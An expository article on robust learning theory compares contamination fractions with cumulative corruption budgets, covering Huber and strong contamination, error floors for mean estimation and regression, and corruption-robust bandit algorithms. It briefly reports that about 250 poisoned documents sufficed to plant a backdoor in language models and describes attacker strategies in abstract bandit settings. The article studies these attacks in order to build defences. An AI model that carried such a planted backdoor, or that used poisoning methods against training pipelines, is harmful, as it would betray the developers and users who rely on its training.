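# Fixed-Fraction Contamination and Cumulative Corruption Budgets in Robust Learning

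## What is corrupted training data, and how is its amount measured?

Corrupted training data is data that differs from what an undisturbed process would have produced. For example, a competitor might post fake reviews of a restaurant, a botnet might inflate the clicks on an advertisement, or a sensor might drift out of calibration. Robust learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning theory that studies what an algorithm can still guarantee when its data is corrupted. Every guarantee requires some limit on the corruption, because an attacker who can rewrite everything can turn any dataset into any other. The theory mainly uses two limits. A *contamination fraction* ε caps the share of samples that the attacker may alter. A *cumulative corruption budget* C caps the total corruption, summed over all samples or all rounds of an interaction.

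The fraction comes from robust statistics and goes back to Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution when a share ε of the observations carries gross errors. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the field. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the budget in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* for bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between actions of unknown value.

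### Sample, learner and attacker

The *clean distribution* P is the process that generates the data when nobody interferes, such as real guests rating a restaurant. Each *sample* is one draw from P, and n is the number of samples. The *learner* is the algorithm that receives the data and returns an output, such as an estimate, a classifier or a rule for acting. The *attacker* changes part of the data before it reaches the learner, and nothing marks the altered entries.

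The "attacker" is a worst-case assumption, and the actual cause of the corruption may be innocent. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose ratings depart from their usual pattern because construction next door makes it temporarily less pleasant. A guarantee against the most damaging changes within the limit also covers accidental changes of the same amount. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, describe the common framework as a two-player game between the learner and a "budget-constrained adversary".

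This attacker works at training time. A test-time attacker instead alters the inputs to a finished model, for example by changing a few pixels so that a classifier mislabels an image. A defense against one kind of attack may not help against the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that hardening a classifier against altered inputs may do nothing to detect a backdoor, which is a hidden response, planted through the training set, to some trigger.

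### Finished datasets and closed loops

In the simplest setting, the learner only draws a conclusion, such as the average rating, from data already collected. In a bandit problem, the learner collects data and draws conclusions at the same time, or "in a closed-loop" (Jamieson, *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*). In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action (also called an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine) and observes only that action's reward.

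The difference matters in film recommendation, for example. Lattimore and Szepesvári note in *Bandit Algorithms* that a service like Netflix shapes its own data by choosing what to show its users. If the algorithm never recommends a film, few people watch it, and the service collects little data about it.

In a bandit problem, an altered reward can therefore bias the learner's conclusion, as an altered entry in a finished dataset would, and also affect which actions the learner tries next. One standard algorithm tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse than the best. Lykouris and colleagues observe that an attacker can get the best action dropped by corrupting only the early rounds, whose number grows like log T. The algorithm then never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

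Offline reinforcement learning falls between the two settings. The dataset is finished, but it records situations, actions and rewards, and the learner must learn a *policy* from it, a rule for which action to take in which situation. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) name healthcare and autonomous driving as typical uses, because trial and error there is risky or expensive.

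### Estimation error, suboptimality and regret

Researchers score the learner differently in each setting.

*Estimation error* is the distance between the learner's estimate and the true value. For the d-dimensional mean μ of the clean distribution P, it is the Euclidean distance ‖μ̂ − μ‖, where μ̂ is the estimate. A learner that computes the average of the corrupted data exactly may still have a large estimation error.

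The *suboptimality* of a learned policy is the expected reward of a comparison policy, usually the best one, minus the expected reward of the learned policy. Ye and colleagues compute both in the uncorrupted environment. If the best treatment rule has an expected reward of 0.90 per patient on some scale of health outcomes and the learned rule has 0.82, the suboptimality is 0.08.

*Regret* is the reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of action a and Xₜ for the reward the learner obtains in round t. Then, in expectation,

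Regret(T) = T · maxₐ μ(a) − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T].

Regret is the total loss over T rounds, so dividing it by T gives the average loss per round. A regret of 500 over 10,000 rounds means the learner gave up an average of 0.05 of reward per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári require a good learner's average regret to tend to zero as T grows. Regret equal to √T meets this requirement, since it is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Dividing by T also puts regret on the same scale as the other two scores. If a regret bound contains a term C, it allows corruption to add as much as C/T to the average regret.

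Papers differ in which rewards they use to compute regret. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner actually receives the corrupted rewards, and regret is computed from those rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses the clean rewards, which suits fake reviews because a fake review changes the recorded rating but not the meal. If C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward, the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, because switching from corrupted to clean rewards changes the best action's total by at most C and the learner's total by at most C. A regret bound that already has a term proportional to C therefore still holds after the switch, with a larger constant.

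### Ten thousand ratings

Suppose a learner wants the average of 10,000 restaurant ratings, each between 0 and 1. One attacker replaces 100 of them with new ones. Another adds 0.01 to every rating; assume none was above 0.99, so all stay in range.

| | Replacing 100 ratings | Shifting all 10,000 by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings altered | 100 | 10,000 |
| Contamination fraction ε | 1% | 100% |
| Largest change to one rating | up to 1 | 0.01 |
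| Sum of all changes | at most 100 | 100 |
| Effect on the average | at most 0.01 | 0.01 |

The relative size of these two attacks depends on how corruption is measured. A *count budget* limits the number of altered samples, however large each change is. By this measure, the replacement uses 100 and the shift uses 10,000. A *magnitude budget* limits the total size of the changes, and neither attack exceeds 100. A theorem that assumes ε = 1% therefore covers the replaced ratings but not the shifted ones, while a theorem for a magnitude budget of 100 covers both.

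The two attacks can do the same harm to a plain average, but they change the data differently. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, describe the contrast as one between "global but sparse" and "dense but local" perturbations. Sparse changes leave most of the data intact, which the learner can exploit. If the genuine ratings cluster around 0.3 and the 100 new ones all equal 1, discarding the top and bottom 1% removes every fake with little loss of accuracy. Trimming doesn't help against the shift, because each remaining rating still carries the extra 0.01. No other method would help either, because the shifted ratings look exactly like honest ratings of a slightly better restaurant. Pittas and Pensia give the general result that if the average shift is at most ρ (a magnitude budget of C = ρn), the sample mean suffers an additional error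 of order ρ, and no estimator can improve on that order, since the attacker can push all points the same way.

Because the ratings in this example lie between 0 and 1, each replacement changes a rating by at most 1, and 100 replacements have a total magnitude of at most 100. If the data were incomes instead, a single altered entry could be arbitrarily large and shift the average by any amount. The count would still be 100, but the total magnitude would have no upper limit. This helps explain why magnitude budgets became common in bandit theory, where researchers routinely assume rewards in a fixed range, and why researchers in robust statistics, who often deal with unbounded measurements, count samples.

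Readers can't tell from the word "budget" which measure a paper uses. The "poisoning budget" in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), for example, is a contamination fraction, defined as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set, with 1% as a typical value.

### What a threat model fixes

A *threat model* is the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a guarantee holds. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four parts of the threat model matter when comparing an ε with a C: what the limit counts, how it grows with the data, when the attacker acts and what it has seen by then, and whether the learner knows the limit.

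A limit on corruption can cap either the number of samples changed or the size of the changes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats bounded changes to samples and arbitrary replacement of up to a set number of samples as separate classes of attack. A limit on size also depends on how size is measured, which matters a lot in high dimensions. Nietert and colleagues limit the average Euclidean length of the shifts. Pittas and Pensia limit the average shift along each single direction, which permits much more corruption. For example, if an attacker adds independent noise of size ρ to every coordinate of every sample in d dimensions, each point moves a distance of about ρ√d, but the average shift along any one direction is only about ρ. In 10,000 dimensions, the first measure is about 100 times the second.

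Bandit papers also differ in how they measure corruption. Lykouris and colleagues measure each round's corruption by the largest change to any action's reward, including actions the learner did not take, whereas Di and Gu count only the change to the reward the learner observed.

**How the limit grows.** Under a fixed fraction ε, the number of samples an attacker can corrupt grows in proportion to the dataset. At 1%, the attacker can corrupt 100 samples out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. This usually leads to an *error floor*, an error that remains however much data arrives. If a budget C stays at 100, the corrupted share of a million samples is only 0.01%. However, C need not stay constant. A theorem may let it grow with T, and setting C = εT makes it grow as fast as it would under a fixed fraction. Some real attacks look more like a constant budget. The survey *From AI-Generated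 Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number of poisoned samples mattered, not their share.

An attacker who corrupts a finished dataset may choose the changes without seeing the data, or may read the whole clean sample first and then choose which entries to replace, which is called *strong contamination*. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that this difference doesn't affect how many samples a learner needs to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution, but for some values of ε it does affect how many are needed to test whether the mean is zero. They suggest that where an attacker who can't see the data is weaker, keeping the training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning.

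In a bandit problem, corruption is *weak* if the attacker must choose it before seeing the learner's action, and *strong* if the attacker can choose it afterward. The attacker that Lykouris and colleagues study is weak because it knows the probability of each action but not which one the learner will draw. Di and Gu study a strong attacker, which sees both the action and its clean reward. This attacker can save its budget for rounds in which the learner takes a rarely chosen action, because standard algorithms for this problem give those observations a very large weight.

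**Whether the learner knows the limit.** A learner "knows" ε or C when its algorithm takes the number as an input. Di and Gu assume a known C. Ye and colleagues do too, but their learner cannot tell which data points the attacker corrupted. An *agnostic learner* is not given the number but still has a guarantee that depends on its true value. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues is agnostic, and its regret bound worsens in proportion to the actual amount of corruption.

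That is not always possible. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that agnostic learning of a policy from a fixed dataset is impossible in general. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) states that a bandit learner facing strong corruption cannot in general keep the known-C guarantee when C is unknown. An upper bound on C is enough to run the known-C algorithm, but the guarantee then scales with that bound, even if the true corruption was far smaller.

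## What can an attacker do with a fixed fraction of the data, and what error remains?

An attacker who alters a fraction ε of the samples can set them to any values, however extreme. The remaining error depends on what the attacker knows when choosing those values and on what the learner may assume about the clean data.

### Three attackers

Huber contamination describes the weakest of the three standard attackers. This attacker chooses one distribution Q of outliers, and every sample then comes independently from the mixture

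(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The attacker may know P and the learner's algorithm, but it must choose Q before the data are drawn, and it cannot coordinate one outlier with another. The number of outliers is random. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10.

Under *oblivious contamination*, the attacker chooses εn positions in the dataset, and the values to put there, before the clean samples are drawn. Canonne and colleagues' definition lets the attacker choose the values jointly, for example by spacing them evenly.

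Under strong contamination, the attacker sees all n clean samples before choosing which εn to replace. It can therefore also remove data selectively, for example by overwriting the 100 lowest readings, whereas an oblivious attacker overwrites clean samples without seeing their values. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces the strong model to work from 2016, half a century after Huber's.

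Each attacker in this sequence can imitate the one before it, so a learner that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. The only complication is that the number of outliers under Huber contamination is random and can exceed εn. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) handles this by halving the Huber rate to ε/2. The number of outliers then very rarely exceeds εn, so a guarantee against a capped attacker at rate ε carries over.

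The gap between these attackers appears in mean testing rather than mean estimation. Canonne and colleagues find that, in sufficiently high dimension d, distinguishing a mean of zero from one at least α away takes on the order of dε²/α⁴ samples against a strong attacker but only dε³/α⁴ against an oblivious one, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 1%, the oblivious case needs a hundredth as many samples.

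### The mean and the median at ε = 1%

Suppose there are n = 10,000 samples, and the clean ones come from a one-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. Without contamination, the sample mean typically differs from μ by about 1/√n = 0.01.

If the attacker raises a single reading by 1,000,000, the sample mean rises by 100, even without the other 99 alterations that ε = 1% allows.

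The median, the middle value when the samples are in order, is much harder to move. An outlier affects it only by lying above or below it, so an outlier at 10 has the same effect as one at 10 million. The best a Huber attacker can do is put every outlier on the same side, say far to the right. The median m of the mixture then satisfies

(1 − ε) · Φ(m − μ) = 1/2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. At ε = 1%, this gives Φ(m − μ) = 0.505 and a shift of 0.0127. A strong attacker can do about twice as much damage by taking 100 samples from below the median and placing them far above it. The new median is roughly the old 51st percentile, which lies 0.025 above μ.

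The median also has an ordinary sampling error of about 1.25/√n, or 0.0125 for 10,000 samples. With a million samples this falls to 0.00125, but the Huber attacker's shift is still 0.0127. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, states the general bound: for ε below 1/3, even under strong contamination, the median's error is at most of order

n^(−1/2) + ε

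with probability at least 95%. The first term is the usual cost of having limited data, and the second is the error floor.

### Why no estimator can remove the floor

No estimator can correct the median's shift, because two situations that call for different answers can produce the same data. The argument below constructs two such situations.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distance is 0.01, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point. For distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, the distance is the area between the curves where p₁ is higher, which equals the area between them where p₂ is higher.

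1. Take two possible clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a total variation distance of ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 1% this is 0.0101.
2. At every point x, take the larger of the two densities. The area under the resulting curve is 1 + ε/(1 − ε) = 1/(1 − ε). Multiplying the curve by 1 − ε brings the area back to 1, so g(x) = (1 − ε) · max(p₁(x), p₂(x)) is itself a probability density.
3. Suppose the clean distribution is P₁. The curve g never falls below (1 − ε)p₁, and the area between them is 1 − (1 − ε) = ε. The attacker uses this gap, divided by ε, as its outlier density q₁. The learner's samples then have density (1 − ε)p₁ + εq₁ = g.
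4. Suppose instead that the clean distribution is P₂. The attacker fills the gap between (1 − ε)p₂ and g in the same way, and the samples again have density g.
5. The learner therefore receives the same kind of data in both cases and has no basis for preferring μ₁ or μ₂. Any number it reports is at least |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 away from one of them.

If P₁ and P₂ are closer together than ε/(1 − ε), the attacker needs only part of its contamination to make them match and can use the rest to add the same outliers to both.

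For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this to 0.0101 gives Δ = 0.0253, so every estimator has a worst-case error of at least half of that, or 0.0127. This bound equals the median's shift under Huber contamination, so with unlimited data no estimator has a better worst case than the median.

The outliers in this proof have density q₁, which is positive only where p₂ exceeds p₁. For these two Gaussians, about 99% of the outliers lie within three standard deviations above the mean, so a filter that discards extreme values would miss nearly all of them. The sample mean fails because the attacker can choose extreme values, but the error floor would remain even if the attacker could not.

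The learner can distinguish two clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, once they are somewhat further apart. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, analyse a simple test that computes the share of samples falling in A, the set of outcomes likelier under P₁ than under P₂. The test then chooses the distribution whose probability for A is closer to that share. An outlier, however extreme, changes the number of samples in A by at most one. If the total variation distance TV between P₁ and P₂ exceeds 2ε, the test's two error probabilities add up to at most 4·exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2). For TV = 0.05, ε = 1% and n = 20,000, this bound is about 0.0005. The test can be run without knowing ε.

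### How the floor depends on the assumptions

The same argument applies to other families of distributions. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves a general version. The error floor is at least of the order of the largest difference in the quantity of interest between two allowed distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). This difference can be larger when the learner must allow for more distributions.

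Suppose the only assumption is that the clean distribution has variance at most 1. One such distribution always produces 0. Another produces 0 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. If the first is the true distribution, a Huber attacker with ε = 1% can add tens until the data match the second. If the second is the true distribution, the attacker can leave the data unchanged. The data contain 1% tens either way, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases, and its estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. For a general ε, the rare value can be as large as about 1/√ε, and it contributes about ε · 1/√ε = √ε to the mean.

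Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar (2019), in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation*, give the corresponding bound in any dimension. If the variance in every direction is at most σ², the error floor is at least of order σ√ε. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that estimators can achieve this order and compare it with the floors under stronger assumptions.

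| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error floor | At ε = 1%, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with known covariance (identity) | ε | 0.01 |
| Identity covariance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |
| None | No finite bound | – |

The last row follows from the same example. Without a limit on the variance, the rare value could be a million instead of 10, and the two candidate means would be 10,000 apart.

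ε alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. At 1% contamination, the error floor is about ten times higher under a bounded-variance assumption alone than under a Gaussian assumption. This ratio grows as ε shrinks, because cutting ε by a factor of 100 lowers the Gaussian floor by a factor of 100 but the bounded-variance floor by only a factor of 10.

The error that remains with unlimited data need not grow with the dimension d, although it does for simple methods. Taking the median of each coordinate leaves an error of order ε in each, and these errors can combine to ε√d. *Tukey's median*, a point that lies as centrally as possible along every direction at once, achieves error of order √(d/n) + ε for Gaussian data, but computing it is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is likely to exist. Kamath describes how two groups overcame this tradeoff between accuracy and speed in 2016. One of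 them found a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε), where the term that remains as n grows does not depend on d.

### Why more data does not help

An estimator is *consistent* if its error tends to zero as the number of samples grows. Under Huber or strong contamination with a constant ε, no estimator of a Gaussian mean is consistent. In the proof above, the density g is the same for every n, so more samples help the learner estimate g but not determine whether g came from contaminating P₁ or P₂. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) notes that Huber contamination also rules out consistent estimation of covariances and linear regression coefficients.

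Contamination hardly matters, however, when the floor is below the ordinary sampling error. For a Gaussian mean, Chen and colleagues find that the best possible squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger, so contamination does not change the order of the error if the number of outliers, εn, is at most about √(nd). In one dimension, this is 100 outliers among 10,000 samples (1%) or 1,000 among a million (0.1%), so the tolerable fraction shrinks as the dataset grows. An estimator can be consistent if ε tends to zero as n grows.

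Estimation can also be consistent at a constant ε if the attacker has less freedom. Linear regression predicts a *response*, such as a patient's blood pressure, from *covariates*, such as age and weight. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) shows that if the attacker can corrupt both covariates and responses, the best error is of order √(d/n) + ε, so more data cannot reduce it below order ε. If the attacker can corrupt only the noise in the responses, and must do so without regard to the covariates, consistent estimation is possible even when ε is close to 1, because the corruption cannot look like a change in the regression coefficient.

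### Different rates for different samples

The models so far apply one ε to the whole dataset. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) instead gives each sample i its own probability εᵢ of corruption. The model is meant for datasets such as medical records pooled from many institutions whose records vary in quality. The learner knows the rates, at least to within a constant factor, but not which samples are corrupt.

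Let N(t) be the number of samples whose rate is at most t. For a one-dimensional Gaussian mean, provided enough samples are fairly clean, the best possible squared error is of order

min over t of [1/N(t) + t²].

An estimator can achieve this by choosing the best threshold t, discarding every sample with a rate above t, and treating the rest as if they all had rate t. The discarded samples are almost useless because an attacker can make them look the same under two nearby candidate means, using the construction from the proof above. In d dimensions, replacing 1/N(t) with d/N(t) gives an upper bound. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this bound is within a factor of √d of the best possible.

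Suppose one hospital supplies 10,000 records, 1% of them corrupted, and others supply 90,000, 20% of them corrupted. Ignoring constants, using only the first hospital's records gives a squared error of 0.0001 from sampling plus 0.0001 from corruption, or an error of about 0.014. Using all the records gives an error of about 0.2, so the learner does better by discarding the 90% that came from the other hospitals.

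The sum of the rates, ε₁ + … + εₙ, is the expected total number of corrupted samples. In the example it is 100 + 18,000 = 18,100. If the same total were spread evenly, every record would have a rate of 18.1% and the error would be about 0.18, roughly thirteen times as large as with the uneven spread. The total alone therefore does not determine the error. Appending a million records that are certain to be corrupt would raise the total by a million without increasing the error, because the learner would discard them all.

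### Regression with a limit on the average rate

In the hospital example, the uneven spread of corruption helps the learner, which knows where corruption is likely. An uneven spread can help the attacker instead if the attacker chooses it. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression under both a uniform and an average limit on corruption. The covariates are clean and Gaussian, and the attacker can corrupt only the responses, but it can use the covariates to decide how.

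Under the uniform limit, each response is corrupt with probability ε, whatever its covariates. If σ is the standard deviation of the clean noise, the best possible error is of order

σ · (√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e ≈ 2.718. Both terms tend to zero as n grows, so consistent estimation is possible at a constant ε, but the second term shrinks extremely slowly. With ε = 1% and d = σ = 1, it is about 0.0046 for a million samples and still 0.0027 for ten billion. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on a floor of order σε, so the gain may be out of practical reach.

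The proof of the error floor also shows why the learner can make progress when there is a single covariate x. To hide a difference of Δ between two possible slopes, the attacker must hide a shift of Δ·|x| in the response. For σ = 1 and small shifts, this takes a contamination rate of about 0.4·Δ·|x|. At large enough |x|, the required rate exceeds ε, so the attacker cannot fully hide the difference there. The learner can therefore concentrate on samples with large |x|, but these are rare in Gaussian data, which is why progress is so slow.

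The second version requires only that the contamination rate average ε over the covariates. The rate may now vary with x, and the expected number of altered responses is at most εn. The attacker can set the rate to 0.4·Δ·|x|, which is low near zero and high at the large values of |x| that the learner relied on. Since |x| averages about 0.8 for a standard Gaussian, an average rate of 1% is enough to hide a slope difference of about 0.03. The attacker then corrupts about 1.3% of responses at |x| = 1 and 3.8% at |x| = 3.

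The floor then returns, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the best possible error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). Both versions have the same expected number of altered responses, so the floor comes entirely from the attacker's freedom to decide where to make the alterations. Letting the attacker alter any εn responses after seeing all the data, a count budget of C = εn, raises the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

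## What can an attacker do with a cumulative budget, and what does a bound in that budget say?

In the regression problem above, the attacker gains by choosing which responses to alter. In a bandit problem, the attacker also gains by choosing when to alter rewards, because early rewards determine which data the learner collects later. A cumulative budget lets the attacker choose this timing, such as by spreading C over all T rounds or using it all at the start.

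### How the budget counts corruption

The model of Lykouris and colleagues has K arms, each with an unknown distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. Every round has four steps.

1. The learner gives each arm a probability.
2. The environment draws a clean reward rₜ(a) for every arm a.
3. The attacker, who knows these rewards, the probabilities and everything that happened earlier, replaces them with corrupted rewards r̃ₜ(a), also between 0 and 1.
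4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's corrupted reward.

The attacker must keep within the budget in every possible run:

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C.

If the attacker lowers one arm's reward by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.1, the round uses 0.3 of the budget. Only the largest change in a round counts, so the attacker can change every other arm's reward by up to that amount without using more. No round can use more than 1, so a budget of 100 lets the attacker completely rewrite at least 100 rounds.

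### The early-rounds attack

The elimination algorithm described earlier tries the arms in turn and keeps an average reward for each. After n pulls of an arm, its average is, with high probability, within about √(log T/n) of its true mean, a distance called the arm's *confidence width*. When the averages of two arms differ by more than the sum of their widths, the algorithm permanently drops the arm with the lower average.

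The *gap* Δ(a) of an arm is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. On clean data, the learner pulls an arm with gap Δ about log T/Δ² times before eliminating it. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about log T/Δ in total.

Suppose there are a million rounds and two arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 for the better arm and 0.5 for the other. If the width is exactly √(ln T/n), clean data separate the arms after about 5,500 pulls of each, for a total regret of about 550.

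Because the algorithm alternates between the arms, the attacker knows when the best arm will come up and sets its reward to 0 each time. After about 220 pulls of each arm, the averages are 0 and 0.5 and each width is 0.25, so the algorithm drops the best arm. The attack uses only about 130 of the corruption budget, because 40% of the targeted rewards were already 0. For the rest of the million rounds, the learner takes the worse arm and loses 0.1 per round, or about 100,000. With ten million rounds, the same attack would use about 155 and cause a regret of about a million.

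### Wider intervals

If the learner knows C, it can allow for the worst case. Total corruption of C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to each confidence width. In the example, this raises the width at 220 pulls from 0.25 to about 0.85, and the algorithm keeps the best arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ over a ≠ a* of [log(KT/δ) + C]/Δ(a),

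where a* is the best arm. The disadvantage is that the learner pays for the C it prepared for, even if no corruption occurs.

### The layered race

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this problem by running two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The attacker must choose the corruption before this random choice, so on average only 1/C of it reaches the slow copy. The slow copy therefore receives about one unit of corruption in total, and slightly wider confidence intervals protect it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too. The fast copy finds the best arm quickly if the data are clean, and the slow copy corrects it if they are corrupted.

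The full algorithm runs about log T layers in parallel and does not need to know C. The learner uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each layer is about half as fast as the previous one and receives about half as much corruption. With high probability, each layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most order log T corruption. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. The early-rounds attack may still make a fast layer drop the best arm. Once a slower layer has dropped the bad arms, the fast layer is empty, and the learner then plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

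With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ over a ≠ a* of [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T]/Δ(a) · log(KT/δ).

When C = 0, this guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than those of the best algorithms for clean data. Otherwise C multiplies the clean regret, because the learner may keep playing a bad arm in the fast layers while it waits for a slow layer to finish. In the example, C is about 130, so the first layer sure to be robust is layer 8, which the learner uses once in 256 rounds. That layer needs at least 5,500 pulls of each arm, which takes about 2.8 million rounds, so the guarantee is still vacuous for T = 1,000,000.

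Lykouris and colleagues also show that only corruption of arm a or of the best arm can increase the regret from arm a.

### An additive bound

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the product of C and the clean regret with a sum. Their bound is of order

K·C + Σ over a ≠ a* of log T/Δ(a),

ignoring a further logarithmic factor in the second term. This algorithm does not need to know C either.

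The algorithm works in epochs, each usually about four times as long as the last, and never drops an arm. Within an epoch it pulls each arm about 1/Δ̂² times, up to a logarithmic factor, where Δ̂ is the arm's gap estimated from the previous epoch. An arm that looks bad gets few pulls, but enough for the algorithm to correct its estimate if the arm looked bad only because of corruption. The order of the pulls is random, so the attacker cannot tell which arm comes next.

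Suppose an epoch of N rounds contains corruption C′. The estimates are then off by order C′/N, so the algorithm can mistake an arm for a good one only if its gap is at most of that order. In the next epoch, it pulls each such arm at most order N times and loses order C′/N each time, for a total loss of order C′ per arm and K·C′ over all K arms. The influence of the error then falls by a factor of eight per epoch, faster than the epochs lengthen, so the later losses add at most a constant multiple of K·C′.

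The additive bound and the bound of Lykouris and colleagues differ greatly when the gaps are small. With K = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and gaps of √(K/T) ≈ 0.003, the best regret without corruption is of order √(KT), or about 3,200. The additive bound stays at this order for C up to about √(T/K), or 316. The bound of Lykouris and colleagues grows like K^1.5·C·√T, which exceeds the number of rounds once C reaches 32.

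Under an additive bound, each unit of reward that the attacker changes adds at most about K units to the learner's regret, however many rounds there are. Gupta and colleagues show that their own algorithm can incur this much regret. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The attacker can make the best arm give 0 throughout one epoch of about C rounds. All the arms then look equally good, so the algorithm pulls each of them about C times in the next epoch, which adds about (K − 1)·C to its regret. If the learner knows C, a modified elimination algorithm reduces the regret per unit of corruption from about K to a constant.

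### Why the regret must grow in proportion to C

No algorithm can guarantee that the reward it loses per unit of corruption stays below some positive constant. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the corruption totals C on average. During these rounds each arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, so no algorithm can tell which is better, even if it knows C. For C = 100, a learner that guesses picks the worse arm in about 100 of the first 200 rounds and loses about 100 in clean reward.

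If regret is counted on the corrupted rewards instead, the same learner loses nothing on average over those 200 rounds. Both arms yield about 100 in total under the corrupted rewards, so guessing does as well as always choosing either one.

Lykouris and colleagues give a different lower bound, which applies even to corrupted rewards, for any algorithm whose expected regret on clean data is of order log T/Δ. Such an algorithm can pull an arm that looks worse only about log T/Δ² times, so there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it hardly pulls that arm. The attacker corrupts the rounds before this stretch to make the best arm look worse, and the algorithm then hardly pulls the best arm for the whole stretch. The regret is then at least of order C with constant probability, for some C that is a power of T.

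### Where a term of order √C comes from

Other papers report regret that grows only with √C. The contrast is clearest in *prediction with expert advice*, where the learner follows one of N experts in each round and afterwards learns how all of them did. Let Δ be the gap between the best expert and the next. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) gives the optimal regret as

log N/Δ + C,

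while Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives it as

log N/Δ + √(C·log N/Δ).

Both bounds are optimal up to a constant factor and hold for variants of the same algorithm, which gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its cumulative loss. With 100 experts, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the bounds are about 1,050 and 260, ignoring constants.

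The coin-toss attack works just as well when the learner sees every expert's result, so regret on clean rewards must grow in proportion to C. The √C result can therefore be right only if it holds for regret on corrupted rewards.

A short calculation shows how √C arises in bandit problems. Let R be the expected regret on corrupted rewards and P the expected regret on clean rewards, and write S for log T · Σ 1/Δ(a), the usual regret without corruption. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) introduced an algorithm that is optimal both for clean random rewards and for entirely adversarial ones, and showed that the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues is a special case of a broader setting it handles. Up to constants, its regret satisfies R ≤ √(S·P), so the less often it takes bad arms, the smaller its regret bound becomes. As shown earlier, R and P differ by at most 2C. Therefore

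R ≤ √(S·(R + 2C)), which implies R ≤ S + √(2·S·C).

Masoudian and Seldin (2021) obtained a bound of this form with smaller logarithmic factors in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*.

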